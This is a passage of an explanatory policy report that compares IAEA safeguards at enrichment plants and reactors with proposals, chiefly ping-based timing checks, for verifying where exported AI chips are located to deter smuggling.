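The six governments agreed on these visits without agreeing on what safeguards were for. The United States thought NPT safeguards should address undeclared material and activities, while West Germany and Japan disagreed. Going into a hall to look for undeclared production seems to presuppose the American view, but the Germans and Japanese accepted the visits as a technical measure and left the legal question open. Some governments also suspected that the United States wanted to stop countries without nuclear weapons from enriching uranium. It probably helped that Britain and the United States, which had nuclear weapons, promised to accept the same approach at their own centrifuge plants.

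Even the three Urenco partners struggled to agree. Walker found in released government files that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make a separate deal with the inspectors for Almelo. He concedes that joint ownership probably slowed the negotiations, but argues that it itself protects against misuse, and that together with limited access it was worth more than a quicker Dutch agreement would have been.

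The project is an encouraging precedent for governments that want verification but distrust each other's motives. However, it was an easier case than an agreement between rivals would be, because all six countries already had centrifuge technology and were allies or close partners.

### What the newer instruments can show

Inspectors visit a few weeks or months apart, which leaves the plant unobserved for long periods. The IAEA guide acknowledges weaknesses in the Hexapartite approach and warns that some plants could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sooner than experts once assumed. The agency has therefore added instruments, most of which measure what enters and leaves the halls.

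The simplest instrument is a load cell, an electronic scale under each cylinder that feeds gas into the plant or collects it. It records the cylinder's changing weight continuously, which shows how much uranium enters and leaves but not how enriched it is. Load cells usually belong to the operator, so inspectors need a way to confirm that the readings are genuine. Sharing the operator's equipment is still attractive because it is often better than the inspectors' own. According to Durst and colleagues, the scales that operators use for their accounts need to be accurate to about 0.01 per cent, whereas the IAEA's portable scale is accurate to between 1 and 5 per cent. Inspectors can test the operator's scales with weights that they keep under seal at the plant.

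An online enrichment monitor supplies what a scale cannot. The instrument sits on a pipe outside the hall. As Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016), in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, explain, it counts gamma rays with an energy characteristic of uranium-235, which gives the amount of that isotope in the pipe. Pressure and temperature readings give the total amount of gas, and so of uranium. The rest is a division:

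enrichment = uranium-235 in the gas ÷ total uranium in the gas

Older monitors needed a radioactive source that had to be replaced every two or three years. The new monitor needs no such source, and inspectors can service it without entering the hall. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*, a presentation by Los Alamos National Laboratory and Urenco on a related instrument, reports accuracy normally better than 1 per cent of the measured value, but also some unexplained jumps in the readings. Uranium that settles on the inside of the pipe also complicates the measurement, because it emits the same gamma rays as the gas. Analysts estimate its contribution from how the count changes with gas pressure, and developers have built a prototype that measures the deposits separately.

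The monitor cannot tell how much gas is flowing, and a plant could make extra uranium at the declared enrichment without changing the reading. So inspectors want to combine it with load cells. Suppose that 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, enter a plant. The plant produces 100 kilograms at 4.5 per cent and 900 kilograms of tails at 0.29 per cent:

(100 × 0.045) + (900 × 0.0029) = 4.5 + 2.6 = 7.1 kg

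The account balances. If the tails contained only 1.8 kilograms of uranium-235, about 0.8 kilograms would be missing, even though the total weight was right. But this check covers only the pipes and cylinders with instruments, so it would not reveal uranium that enters and leaves by another connection. This is one reason inspectors still need to visit the halls.

Inspectors have also taken environmental samples since 1996. They wipe surfaces in the plant with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of highly enriched uranium. Tiny leaks make these particles difficult to remove completely, so a sample can reveal production that happened long before the visit. But the analysis takes time, and it cannot show how much material the plant made. It also cannot give early warning that someone is preparing to misuse the plant, because the particles will have ordinary enrichment levels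 until production of highly enriched uranium begins.

Some of these instruments can send their data to an office at the plant or to IAEA headquarters. The agency then learns quickly when a reading changes or an instrument fails, and needs fewer visits. But a detailed record of pressures and flows could reveal how well the centrifuges perform, so operators want to limit what leaves the site. The guide suggests that, if necessary, inspectors could view such records at the plant with staff present and leave them there.

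In January 2016 the IAEA was using the new enrichment monitor at Natanz in Iran. World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA* reported that the monitor would check around the clock that enrichment stayed below 3.67 per cent, the limit in Iran's agreement with six world powers. Iran later removed the monitors. According to the US nuclear security agency, NNSA (2016), American national laboratories had developed the device and transferred it to the IAEA. An inspected state might reasonably want to examine such a device before accepting it.

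Inspectors' visits continue alongside newer instruments. In Europe, the IAEA and the European Commission have introduced an approach that relies more on remote data, but inspectors still enter at short notice, partly to confirm that the data recorded in their absence are genuine and reflect what the plant was doing.

### How quickly would inspectors notice?

In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) considered a severe test in which the operator of a hypothetical plant switches one of its eight similar units to making weapons-grade uranium while the other seven run as usual. The plant can perform 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year (the standard measure of enrichment capacity), enough to supply about 30 large reactors.

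Under the three Princeton researchers' assumptions, the plant could then make 17 significant quantities a month, or more than one every two days. Preparation would take more time, but perhaps only days. The researchers call their figures a rough guide. Even so, a one-month target for detecting highly enriched uranium looks far too slow for a plant of this size, and four visits a year look far too few.

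The study's main defence against misuse is a set of unattended instruments. The feed, product and tails pipes of all eight units would each have an enrichment monitor, 24 in total. Load cells would weigh the cylinders at each unit, and automatic stations would check every cylinder before it left the plant. The misuse should be detectable because it would require stopping the normal flow through at least one unit.

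That conclusion depends heavily on the load cells, which the operator partly controls. Goldston and colleagues therefore want the IAEA to have its own flow meters, under its own seal, beside the enrichment monitors. The flow can also stop for legitimate maintenance. If units often shut down for repairs, inspectors cannot rush to the plant every time, and an operator could use a repair as cover.

Several proposed tools could help inspectors tell a repair from something worse. Laser detectors could pick up hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride escapes into moist air, as a sign that someone had opened a pipe. Cameras could watch the pipework while software reported any change without sending a picture. More speculatively, robots could patrol with neutron detectors to look for hidden cylinders. In 2016 the enrichment monitors were just coming into use, but much of the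 rest was still in development or only an idea.

The study argues that detection would be quick but does not calculate a time. It suggests that each instrument might send a status signal about every six hours. If the instruments detected the problem immediately, the IAEA could know within about six hours and ask to enter the hall two hours later, provided inspectors were already nearby. The study does not estimate how likely the instruments are to detect the problem, which matters as much as the interval between signals.

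The signal would consist of two bits, one showing whether the instrument was working and the other showing whether operations looked normal or a person needed to check. An operator would reveal almost nothing by sending it. But inspectors who received only this signal would have to trust the instrument and software that produced it, because they could not examine the evidence themselves.

### Why false alarms must be rare

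With so many signals, even a reliable instrument could cause trouble. The 24 enrichment monitors alone, reporting every six hours, would send

24 × 4 × 365 = 35,040 signals a year

If one signal in a thousand were a false alarm, inspectors would receive about 35 false alarms a year, two and a half times the highest number of unannounced visits that Durst and colleagues give for a plant. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, but it would be respectable for many kinds of detector. Reducing false alarms to one in ten years would require a rate of about one in 350,000.

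An unnecessary visit costs the operator and the IAEA money, and the damage to trust could be worse. If inspectors repeatedly found nothing, the operator would complain, the IAEA would lose credibility and staff would be tempted to ignore the next alarm. A real discovery could go within hours to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees its work. So could a refusal to let inspectors in, even if a faulty sensor had prompted the visit.

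Goldston and colleagues propose that the IAEA look for several independent signs before it demands access. Suppose that inspectors respond only when two of the three monitors on a unit raise an alarm in the same six-hour period. If each monitor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, and their faults are unrelated, false alarms would trigger a response about once in 30 years. In practice, some faults are related, since a power cut could affect all three monitors. The rule would also ignore misuse that only one monitor could detect.

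Operators would benefit from accepting the instruments. At present they may have to keep enriched uranium on site until an inspector has checked the cylinder. With an automatic station and suitable seals, they could ship it without waiting, which would also reduce the stock available for misuse.

### Machines the host may run but not open

At some enrichment plants, even the host country is not allowed to examine the centrifuges. The supplier delivers them as sealed units, and the operator runs them without access to the design or permission to take them apart. The industry calls this a "black box" arrangement.

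France agreed to use centrifuges on a black-box basis at the Georges Besse II plant at Tricastin, which started production in 2011. The centrifuges come from the Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco and the French nuclear company Areva (now Orano) came to own jointly. In a treaty signed at Cardiff in 2005, France and the three Urenco governments set the terms for the joint venture and the protection of its technology. Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, also uses the company's centrifuges on a black-box basis, under an earlier agreement between the United States and the same three governments.

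These arrangements show that a country with a large nuclear industry will sometimes run foreign equipment it is not allowed to open, if the equipment is good enough. France obtained a modern plant without developing a competitive centrifuge of its own. But both hosts are allies of the supplier states and already had nuclear weapons, so neither needed the machines for a secret weapons programme. The two cases therefore provide little evidence of how well a sealed casing would protect the design from a host that badly wanted it.

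Sealing a centrifuge also does not control how the host uses it. A host that cannot copy the machine may still be able to change what it produces by changing the pipes around it. The supplier can withhold spare parts and technical help, but good centrifuges run for many years without repair, so withholding these may take a long time to have any effect. Inspectors would have as much reason to visit a plant full of sealed machines as any other plant.

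### Measuring around the secret

Inspectors can check an enrichment plant without knowing how a centrifuge's rotor works, because the machine does not create or destroy uranium-235. All the uranium-235 that goes in must either come out or remain inside, so inspectors can look for it with instruments on the pipes and occasional visits, as long as they know where all the pipes lead.

AI chips offer no equivalent sum. An outsider could measure a data centre's electricity use and the quantity of data passing through its cables, but these figures would not necessarily distinguish a forbidden computation from a permitted one of similar size. Urenco could let inspectors measure the gas because its most valuable secrets were in the machines. In a data centre, the code and data passing through the chips may be worth more than anything an inspector could learn from the chips themselves, so a monitor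 that read this flow would expose what the owner wants to protect. A chip could avoid this by reporting only a verdict, like the two-bit signal in the Princeton study, but it would then be measuring its own behaviour while the inspected party had possession of it.

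## Can a reactor be designed to be harder to misuse?

Most reactors are easier to verify than reprocessing or enrichment plants because inspectors can count the fuel, although some newer designs lack this advantage. An owner can misuse a reactor by taking fuel from the declared stock, or by placing undeclared uranium in or near the core, where neutrons turn some of it into plutonium. According to the IAEA's reactor guide, such secret plutonium production can be difficult to detect.

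### Counting the fuel

Light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, shut down to refuel, typically every 12 to 18 months. While the core is open, inspectors can count the assemblies, look for their Cerenkov glow and, if possible, read their identification numbers. After the operator closes the reactor, inspectors seal it so that nobody can reach the fuel before the next shutdown without breaking the seal. Inspectors usually attach the seal to the slab or shield above the vessel instead of the vessel itself. One arrangement combines a metal seal with an electronic one.

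An owner could hide a missing fuel assembly from a count by putting a dummy in its place, or by borrowing an assembly from another site for the day of the inspection. Inspectors therefore measure some of the fuel as well as counting it, and sometimes visit several facilities at the same time. Counting also works only if each assembly stays whole. Some plants can take assemblies apart to replace a faulty fuel rod, so inspectors have to watch that work separately.

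Inspectors rely on continuous fuel monitors at reactors that refuel while running, such as the CANDU. If a monitor fails, they may have to check bundles of used fuel already stacked in layers under water. The guide suggests installing backup instruments and dividing the store into separately sealed sections, so that one failure does not cast doubt on all the fuel.

In a pebble-bed reactor, the fuel consists of graphite balls about the size of a tennis ball, with tiny coated particles of uranium inside. The balls move slowly through the core, and a machine measures each one to decide whether to send it round again. According to Cipiti, Cheng and colleagues, in *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection White Papers*, a state would need to divert between 50,000 and 100,000 pebbles to obtain a significant quantity of uranium or plutonium. For plutonium, that works out at roughly a tenth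 of a gram in each pebble:

8,000 g ÷ 75,000 pebbles ≈ 0.11 g

Two used fuel assemblies from a large light-water reactor can contain enough material for a weapon. To get as much from a pebble-bed reactor, a thief would have to move several tonnes of pebbles and then extract the material from its coatings, and nobody yet has a mature industrial process for doing that. Dividing the fuel among so many pebbles therefore makes the reactor harder to misuse, but it also makes the fuel harder to verify, because inspectors cannot realistically track every pebble. They would have to treat the fuel almost as a bulk material, with cameras on the handling system and monitors that can tell fresh, used and damaged fuel from plain graphite balls.

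Some molten-salt reactors dissolve the fuel in the liquid salt, so there are no separate fuel items to count. The accounting resembles that of a reprocessing plant. The IAEA guide noted in 2014 that most of the necessary instruments did not yet exist. The salt is so radioactive that removing it would be difficult and dangerous. If the operator also cleans the salt on site, the accounting requirements are the most demanding of any design that Cipiti and colleagues cover. Other versions replace the salt every four to eight years, which moves much of the accounting problem to the plant that processes the old salt.

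### The search for a technical fix

In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter called for an international study of alternative fuel cycles because he worried that the spread of civil nuclear power would help more countries make weapons. A fuel cycle runs from uranium mining to waste disposal, including any reprocessing. The resulting study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), ran from October 1977 to February 1980. By the end it involved 66 countries and five international organisations, whose experts held 134 working-group meetings, according to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*. The study was technical, and its results did not bind the participants.

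The European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980), a summary for European governments, reports that new technical processes could make only a limited contribution to non-proliferation. Every fuel cycle carried some risk, but none was inherently incompatible with non-proliferation. INFCE's experts could not rank the cycles in the abstract because the risks depended on circumstances that would change. They also considered the decision to acquire nuclear weapons essentially political, and civil nuclear power neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to make them.

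The Commission ranked institutional measures, such as international storage of plutonium and multinational ownership of sensitive plants, as most important, followed by better safeguards and then technical measures. But it had an interest in this ranking, because it wanted European countries to remain free to reprocess fuel and develop fast reactors, which can run on plutonium. It took INFCE's results as support for that position. INFCE also needed the agreement of 66 countries, which were unlikely to condemn a technology that several of them were building. Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions, points out that the working groups' reports contain no policy recommendations.

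Many research reactors used highly enriched uranium, and one technical measure the Commission's summary suggests is fuel of low or medium enrichment instead. According to the IAEA guide, fuel that starts at 93 per cent uranium-235 is often still above 20 per cent after extensive use, so the agency still counts it as highly enriched. Switching to low-enriched fuel removes a stock of material that a state could use fairly directly in a weapon, but the state could still use the reactor to make plutonium from uranium targets.

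### Scoring a design

The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) is a more systematic attempt to compare designs. The forum, an international programme to develop six new types of reactor, set up a working group on the method in 2002. Analysts first describe the threat, including the state that might misuse the reactor. They then identify the material or equipment the state might want and trace each route, or pathway, to it.

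Drawing on formal expert judgement, the analysts rate every pathway on six measures, in bands from "very low" to "very high". The result is a profile of each pathway rather than a single score for the reactor.

The ratings below are invented to show how the method works. They concern a state that secretly removes used fuel from a light-water reactor and extracts the plutonium.

| Measure | What it covers | State with reprocessing experience | State without it |
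|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation technical difficulty | Skills and equipment the state needs | Low | High |
| Proliferation cost | Money and staff the state needs | Low | High |
| Proliferation time | How long the project takes | Low | High |
| Fissile material type | How suitable the material is for a weapon | Medium | Medium |
| Detection probability | Chance that safeguards reveal the project | High | High |
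| Detection resource efficiency | How well inspectors' effort pays off | High | High |

Three of the six ratings differ between the two states, although the reactor is identical. This is the main objection to such scores, and INFCE had made much the same point about fuel cycles. The forum's method at least makes the assumption about the state explicit. A designer can reasonably use it to compare two layouts for the same hypothetical state, but it is much less useful for certifying a reactor as proliferation-resistant for any buyer. A reactor may operate for 60 years, during which the government can change and the country's engineers can acquire skills they lacked at first, partly by running the reactor.

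The state's strategy also matters. Cipiti and colleagues consider, among other threats, "breakout", in which a state openly abandons its commitments and uses its civil facilities to make weapons. A high probability of detection does little to stop a state that no longer minds being caught, so the important factor is how long it would take to finish making a weapon.

Analysts also disagree about whether to count safeguards at all. The forum's method covers both the physical design and outside measures such as inspections. The UK's National Nuclear Laboratory gives no credit for safeguards when it compares options, although it expects them to apply in full in practice (NNL 2019). A reactor whose main virtue is being easy to inspect would therefore do better under the forum's method than under the laboratory's.

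The working group tried its full method on a hypothetical sodium-cooled reactor, according to *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Methodology*. The group later wrote qualitative overviews of the six reactor types with the committees developing them. Cipiti and colleagues' summary mentions features in all six that could help proliferation resistance. That may well be true, but it does little to help a government choose between the reactors.

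### Reactors that arrive sealed

The conflict between restricting access and allowing verification is clearest in small modular reactors, which companies hope to build largely in factories. According to Mayhew's *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, the IAEA listed more than 80 designs in 18 countries in 2022. For many of these designs, companies plan to load the fuel at the factory, seal the core and export the reactor as a complete unit. The buyer would have little reason to open it and might not need its own equipment for handling fuel.

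Cipiti and colleagues suggest that inspectors could treat an entire sealed reactor as one item. That would make accounting very simple, since an intact seal would show that nobody had removed any fuel, though not what was inside when the factory closed the vessel. If the seal failed, inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge over the whole core at once, and could not easily open the reactor to check.

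Many of the developers are in nuclear-weapon states, which Mayhew points out have no obligation to let the IAEA verify the fuel before export. By the time the buyer, usually a non-nuclear-weapon state, takes control, the fuel is no longer visible. The buyer must also give the IAEA early design information, but that information belongs to a foreign company, often a private start-up, that has no duty to provide it. Mayhew asks who would supply it in these cases and finds no settled answer.

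The exporting state could invite inspectors to the factory to verify the fuel as workers load it and seal the reactor before shipment. The IAEA can already do much the same with nuclear material under the voluntary offer agreements. This would require the exporter's consent and more of the IAEA's time, but it would be much easier than establishing the contents of a closed reactor after delivery.

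Long-life cores could also make misuse harder to detect. To run for years without new fuel, a core has to start with more than it immediately needs. Designers compensate with burnable absorbers, which soak up the surplus neutrons and gradually lose their effect. The IAEA guide warns that uranium targets could affect the core in a similar way, so a state might be able to make plutonium without changing the readings that inspectors monitor. The guide recommends that designers show there is no way to insert or remove a target. Inspectors would then check the reactor before it started and rely on seals and cameras afterwards.

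Even checking whether a remote reactor is running could be harder. A small one gives off so little heat that satellites may not be able to detect it. The guide suggests looking for indirect signs, such as lights in a village that has no other source of power.

### What the vendors have done

Westinghouse, the American reactor company, has considered safeguards from the beginning in its design for the eVinci, a very small reactor. Mayhew describes a 2023 paper in which the company examined how safeguards affect the business case for a new reactor. Safeguards can add to building and running costs, require more design work and make the date of approval less certain, but they can also open up markets in countries that require international safeguards. Westinghouse concluded that the net effect of safeguards by design was positive for the eVinci.

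This is encouraging, because a company that expects the work to help it sell more reactors has a commercial reason to do it. But this is the company's own forecast about a product it wants to sell. Westinghouse also wanted designers to deal directly with the IAEA in the earliest stages, instead of going through the national safeguards authority. That makes sense for a factory-sealed reactor, since the host state may not be known when engineers settle the shape of the vessel.

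In January 2025, GE Hitachi published a more detailed document on the BWRX-300, a small light-water reactor. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 28* (2025) is the safeguards chapter of its submission for a British review that examines a design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The reactor has conventional fuel and a storage pool, so inspectors would face few of the problems of a sealed core.

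In the chapter, GE Hitachi claims that the design process followed the IAEA's reactor guide, and cites reviews at set points that confirm the safeguards information is adequate. However, the supporting sections mostly describe what the British regulator will want to know. They contain little about how the layout would help an inspector, such as where cameras would go or how cables would pass through the walls. GE Hitachi leaves much of the remaining work, including the detailed accounting arrangements, to the company that eventually operates the reactor.

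That division of work is understandable early in a review, and an operator will know things about its site that a vendor cannot. But by the time an operator takes over, it may be too late for some of the cheapest ways to help inspectors. The IAEA may also decide not to apply safeguards to a BWRX-300 in the United Kingdom, which is a nuclear-weapon state.

The IAEA has tried to reach designers directly. Madden wrote before the agency's November 2026 safeguards symposium that the plans for it included a training day for engineers and project managers on new reactor designs and an evening for companies to present their technology.

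### How much time does a barrier buy?

A reactor's design can delay misuse or make it easier to notice, but it can seldom prevent misuse by an owner with enough time and good engineers. A state that possesses a sealed reactor can eventually cut it open. If it lacks the shielded rooms and chemists to extract plutonium from the fuel, it can build the rooms and train the chemists. The delay is useful only if other countries find out and act before the work is finished:

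time to detect + time to respond < time to overcome the barrier

Suppose a state needed 18 months to open a reactor's core and turn its contents into weapons material. If inspectors discovered a broken seal three months in, other governments would have 15 months to respond. Without inspections, the same barrier might give them no useful time.

The owner of an AI chip can likewise hire engineers to work on it. But cutting open one reactor does not open any others, whereas a method of defeating a limit in a chip's firmware might work on every chip of the same model. Delay may also be worth more for chips. Plutonium and enriched uranium remain usable in weapons for decades, while an AI chip that takes its owner two years to unlock will by then be slower than newer chips.

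## How can an AI chip show where it is?

IAEA inspectors know where every declared reactor is, but American officials often do not know where an exported AI chip is, because several companies may own it before it reaches a data centre. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the restrictions, has to find diverted chips through trade records, intelligence, tips and checks at customers' sites. Location verification would add evidence from the chips themselves.

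### How many chips go missing?

Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives someone a chance to divert it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a trade in which a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia, the American chip designer, is liable for what a reseller does only if it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips, but it is not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out.

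Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 466,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90 per cent interval from 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. The median is equivalent in computing power to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, and it estimated how many chips dealers in China were selling. The known cases of diversion came to about 157,000 chips, more than four-fifths of them in two cases, and prosecutors had not yet proved most of the allegations in court. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that has been detected, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10 and 80 per cent.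 For example, if the known cases amounted to 100,000 chips, the true total would be between 125,000 and a million.

Other estimates overlap with this one. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. But Epoch AI took part of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, though customs figures can also disagree for other reasons. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, partly through purchases by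 universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

### Timing the reply

The leading proposal is ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a short message, or ping, from a trusted server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made the case for the method in 2024. Researchers had already developed similar techniques for cloud storage.

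The regulator, or someone it trusts, sets up "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it and returns the result. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare an answer in advance or replay an old one.

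Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to travel there and back, so

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than

(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km

from the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delays. Each landmark's measurement draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles.

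An unsigned outline for implementing the method, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds practical details. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to pass on the signed messages. The owner must open the data centre's firewall to the landmarks. Each landmark takes about 20 measurements and keeps the shortest, because congestion can only delay a signal.

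The outline also recommends calibration. Landmarks ping each other over known distances to learn how far signals usually get in a given time, and the system uses those measurements to draw a smaller circle. It would set the limit so that about 95 per cent of the observed distances fall below it. This gives a more useful location but a less certain one, because signals will occasionally exceed the calibrated limit, though they can never exceed the speed of light. An owner with an unusually fast private line could take advantage of this.

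In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how precisely timing can locate rented Nvidia chips. In one test, they got usable timings from 30 distant servers for a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia. The tightest timing placed the machine only within 3,168 kilometres of a server, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik. They did much better with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices, because it had many more devices near the machines. It placed a B200 chip within 44 kilometres of its stated data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 79 kilometres of it. An older V100 chip had fewer devices nearby, and they could place it only within 270 kilometres.

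One of the 169 devices in the B200 test gave a physically impossible reading, apparently because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers discarded it. They also timed replies from the host computer's network port instead of signed replies from the chip. The results therefore support the claim that timing can identify the right country in many cases, but they do not show how well the full method would resist a smuggler.

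### Why a slow reply proves so little

A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is little evidence of where the chip is, because the owner can make even a nearby chip reply slowly.

Suppose a customer claims to have a chip in Kuala Lumpur when it is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur cannot get a reply from Shenzhen in under 25 milliseconds, so if BIS requires an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip will fail the check. But a reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes both cities. BIS would get the same result from a chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur but has a very bad connection.

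A quick reply from the chip to a server in Shenzhen would show that the chip is nearby, but a smuggler would only have to delay the reply or block the server to prevent this. The method therefore cannot by itself show that a chip is in a forbidden country if its owner wants to hide it. It can let an honest owner prove that a chip is where it should be, and give BIS a reason to investigate chips whose owners fail to provide that proof. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) similarly argues that an implausibly wide range of possible locations would itself be suspicious.

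A chip's location is harder to verify near a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so a server on the Taiwanese shore there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is on the mainland opposite. Regulators would need many landmarks in such places, and perhaps another method as well. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the system also provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler can divert a chip before anyone has switched it on, and BIS would notice only if it expected the chip to respond by a certain date.

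All of this assumes that the signing key stays in the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key and use another device in the permitted country to answer in the chip's place.

### How ping compares with the alternatives

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning (GPS), methods that infer a location from the networks a chip connects to, and ping. CSET considered whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

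Avellar and Grunewald, who rated several of the same methods for effectiveness, reached somewhat different conclusions.

| Method | How it works | Meets CSET's four criteria? | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit and check the chips | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips in for checking | No | High, if requests are random and at short notice |
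| Video inspection | Inspectors view the data centre remotely | No | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a record of the chips | No | Not rated |
| GPS | The chip's location comes from satellite signals | No | Not rated |
| Network topology | The chip's location comes from its network connections | No | Not rated |
| Ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes | High |

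The case against GPS is fairly clear. IAPS notes that someone can fake a signal with equipment costing about $200, and satellite signals often do not reach the inside of a data centre. Video is less trustworthy now that AI can generate a convincing feed. The disagreement over mail-in inspections is harder to resolve. An owner cannot easily return a randomly chosen chip within days if it is in China, but CSET wanted a method that is secure as well as effective against most smugglers.

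CSET endorses ping cautiously. It expects the method to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but finds "significant shortcomings" that limit the benefit, and thinks policymakers have given them too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. A failed ping also doesn't show who diverted the chip, so CSET wants physical inspections to follow up the leads, although inspections were never the better value in its cost simulation.

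CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, and decide after a trial whether to require a particular one. It wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. If companies adopt ping, a third party certified by BIS should run the servers, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest.

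### Is it feasible, and would it mean anything?

Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale and that owners could easily disable pings or send them through proxies. Hoefer is right that an owner can switch the check off, although a chip that stops answering will attract attention if somebody is keeping a list of chips. The point about proxies is weaker. A proxy in Kuala Lumpur can make an ordinary internet user appear to be in Malaysia, but if the signing key is in a chip in Shenzhen, the proxy must forward the landmark's number there and wait for the answer, so the delay the landmark measures will include the trip to Shenzhen and back.

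The evidence on whether location checks are feasible has moved in their supporters' favour. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer now at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the chips already had the necessary hardware and that Nvidia would need only a firmware update. AI Frontiers also cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still described tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the original report in MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia never put this in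 writing and did not respond to a request to confirm it.

Hoefer's stronger objection is that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might be training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and pinging it does not reveal which. This mattered less when the export rules were mostly about where chips were, because Chinese customers could generally rent chips abroad legally. In November 2026 BIS issued rules to restrict such remote access, so a chip's location is now less likely to show whether someone is using it legally.

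Hoefer also worried that a tracking system would expose sensitive sites to attack. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, had already told AI Frontiers that pinging a chip reveals only its rough location and nothing about the work it is doing. This is a good answer about the signal, but it does not address the central record of intended locations that CSET recommends, which would be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service.

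### A thousand false alarms a day

Honest companies, Hoefer argued, would have to spend time and money dealing with false positives. How much depends on the error rate and on what BIS does about each alarm. Suppose that landmarks check one million chips every day and that an honest chip has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing by mistake:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a day

The system would produce 365,000 false alarms a year. That is 3,000 every three days, about the number of field verifications the IAEA carries out in a year.

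On any one day, most of the alarms could still be genuine. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips make up roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If 3 per cent of the million chips were in the wrong place and failed every check, there would be 30,000 genuine alarms and fewer than 1,000 false ones. But the same smuggled chips would fail each day, while the false alarms would affect different chips, so after a month about 29,000 chips in the right place would have failed at least once. These would make up almost half of a list of every chip that had ever failed a check.

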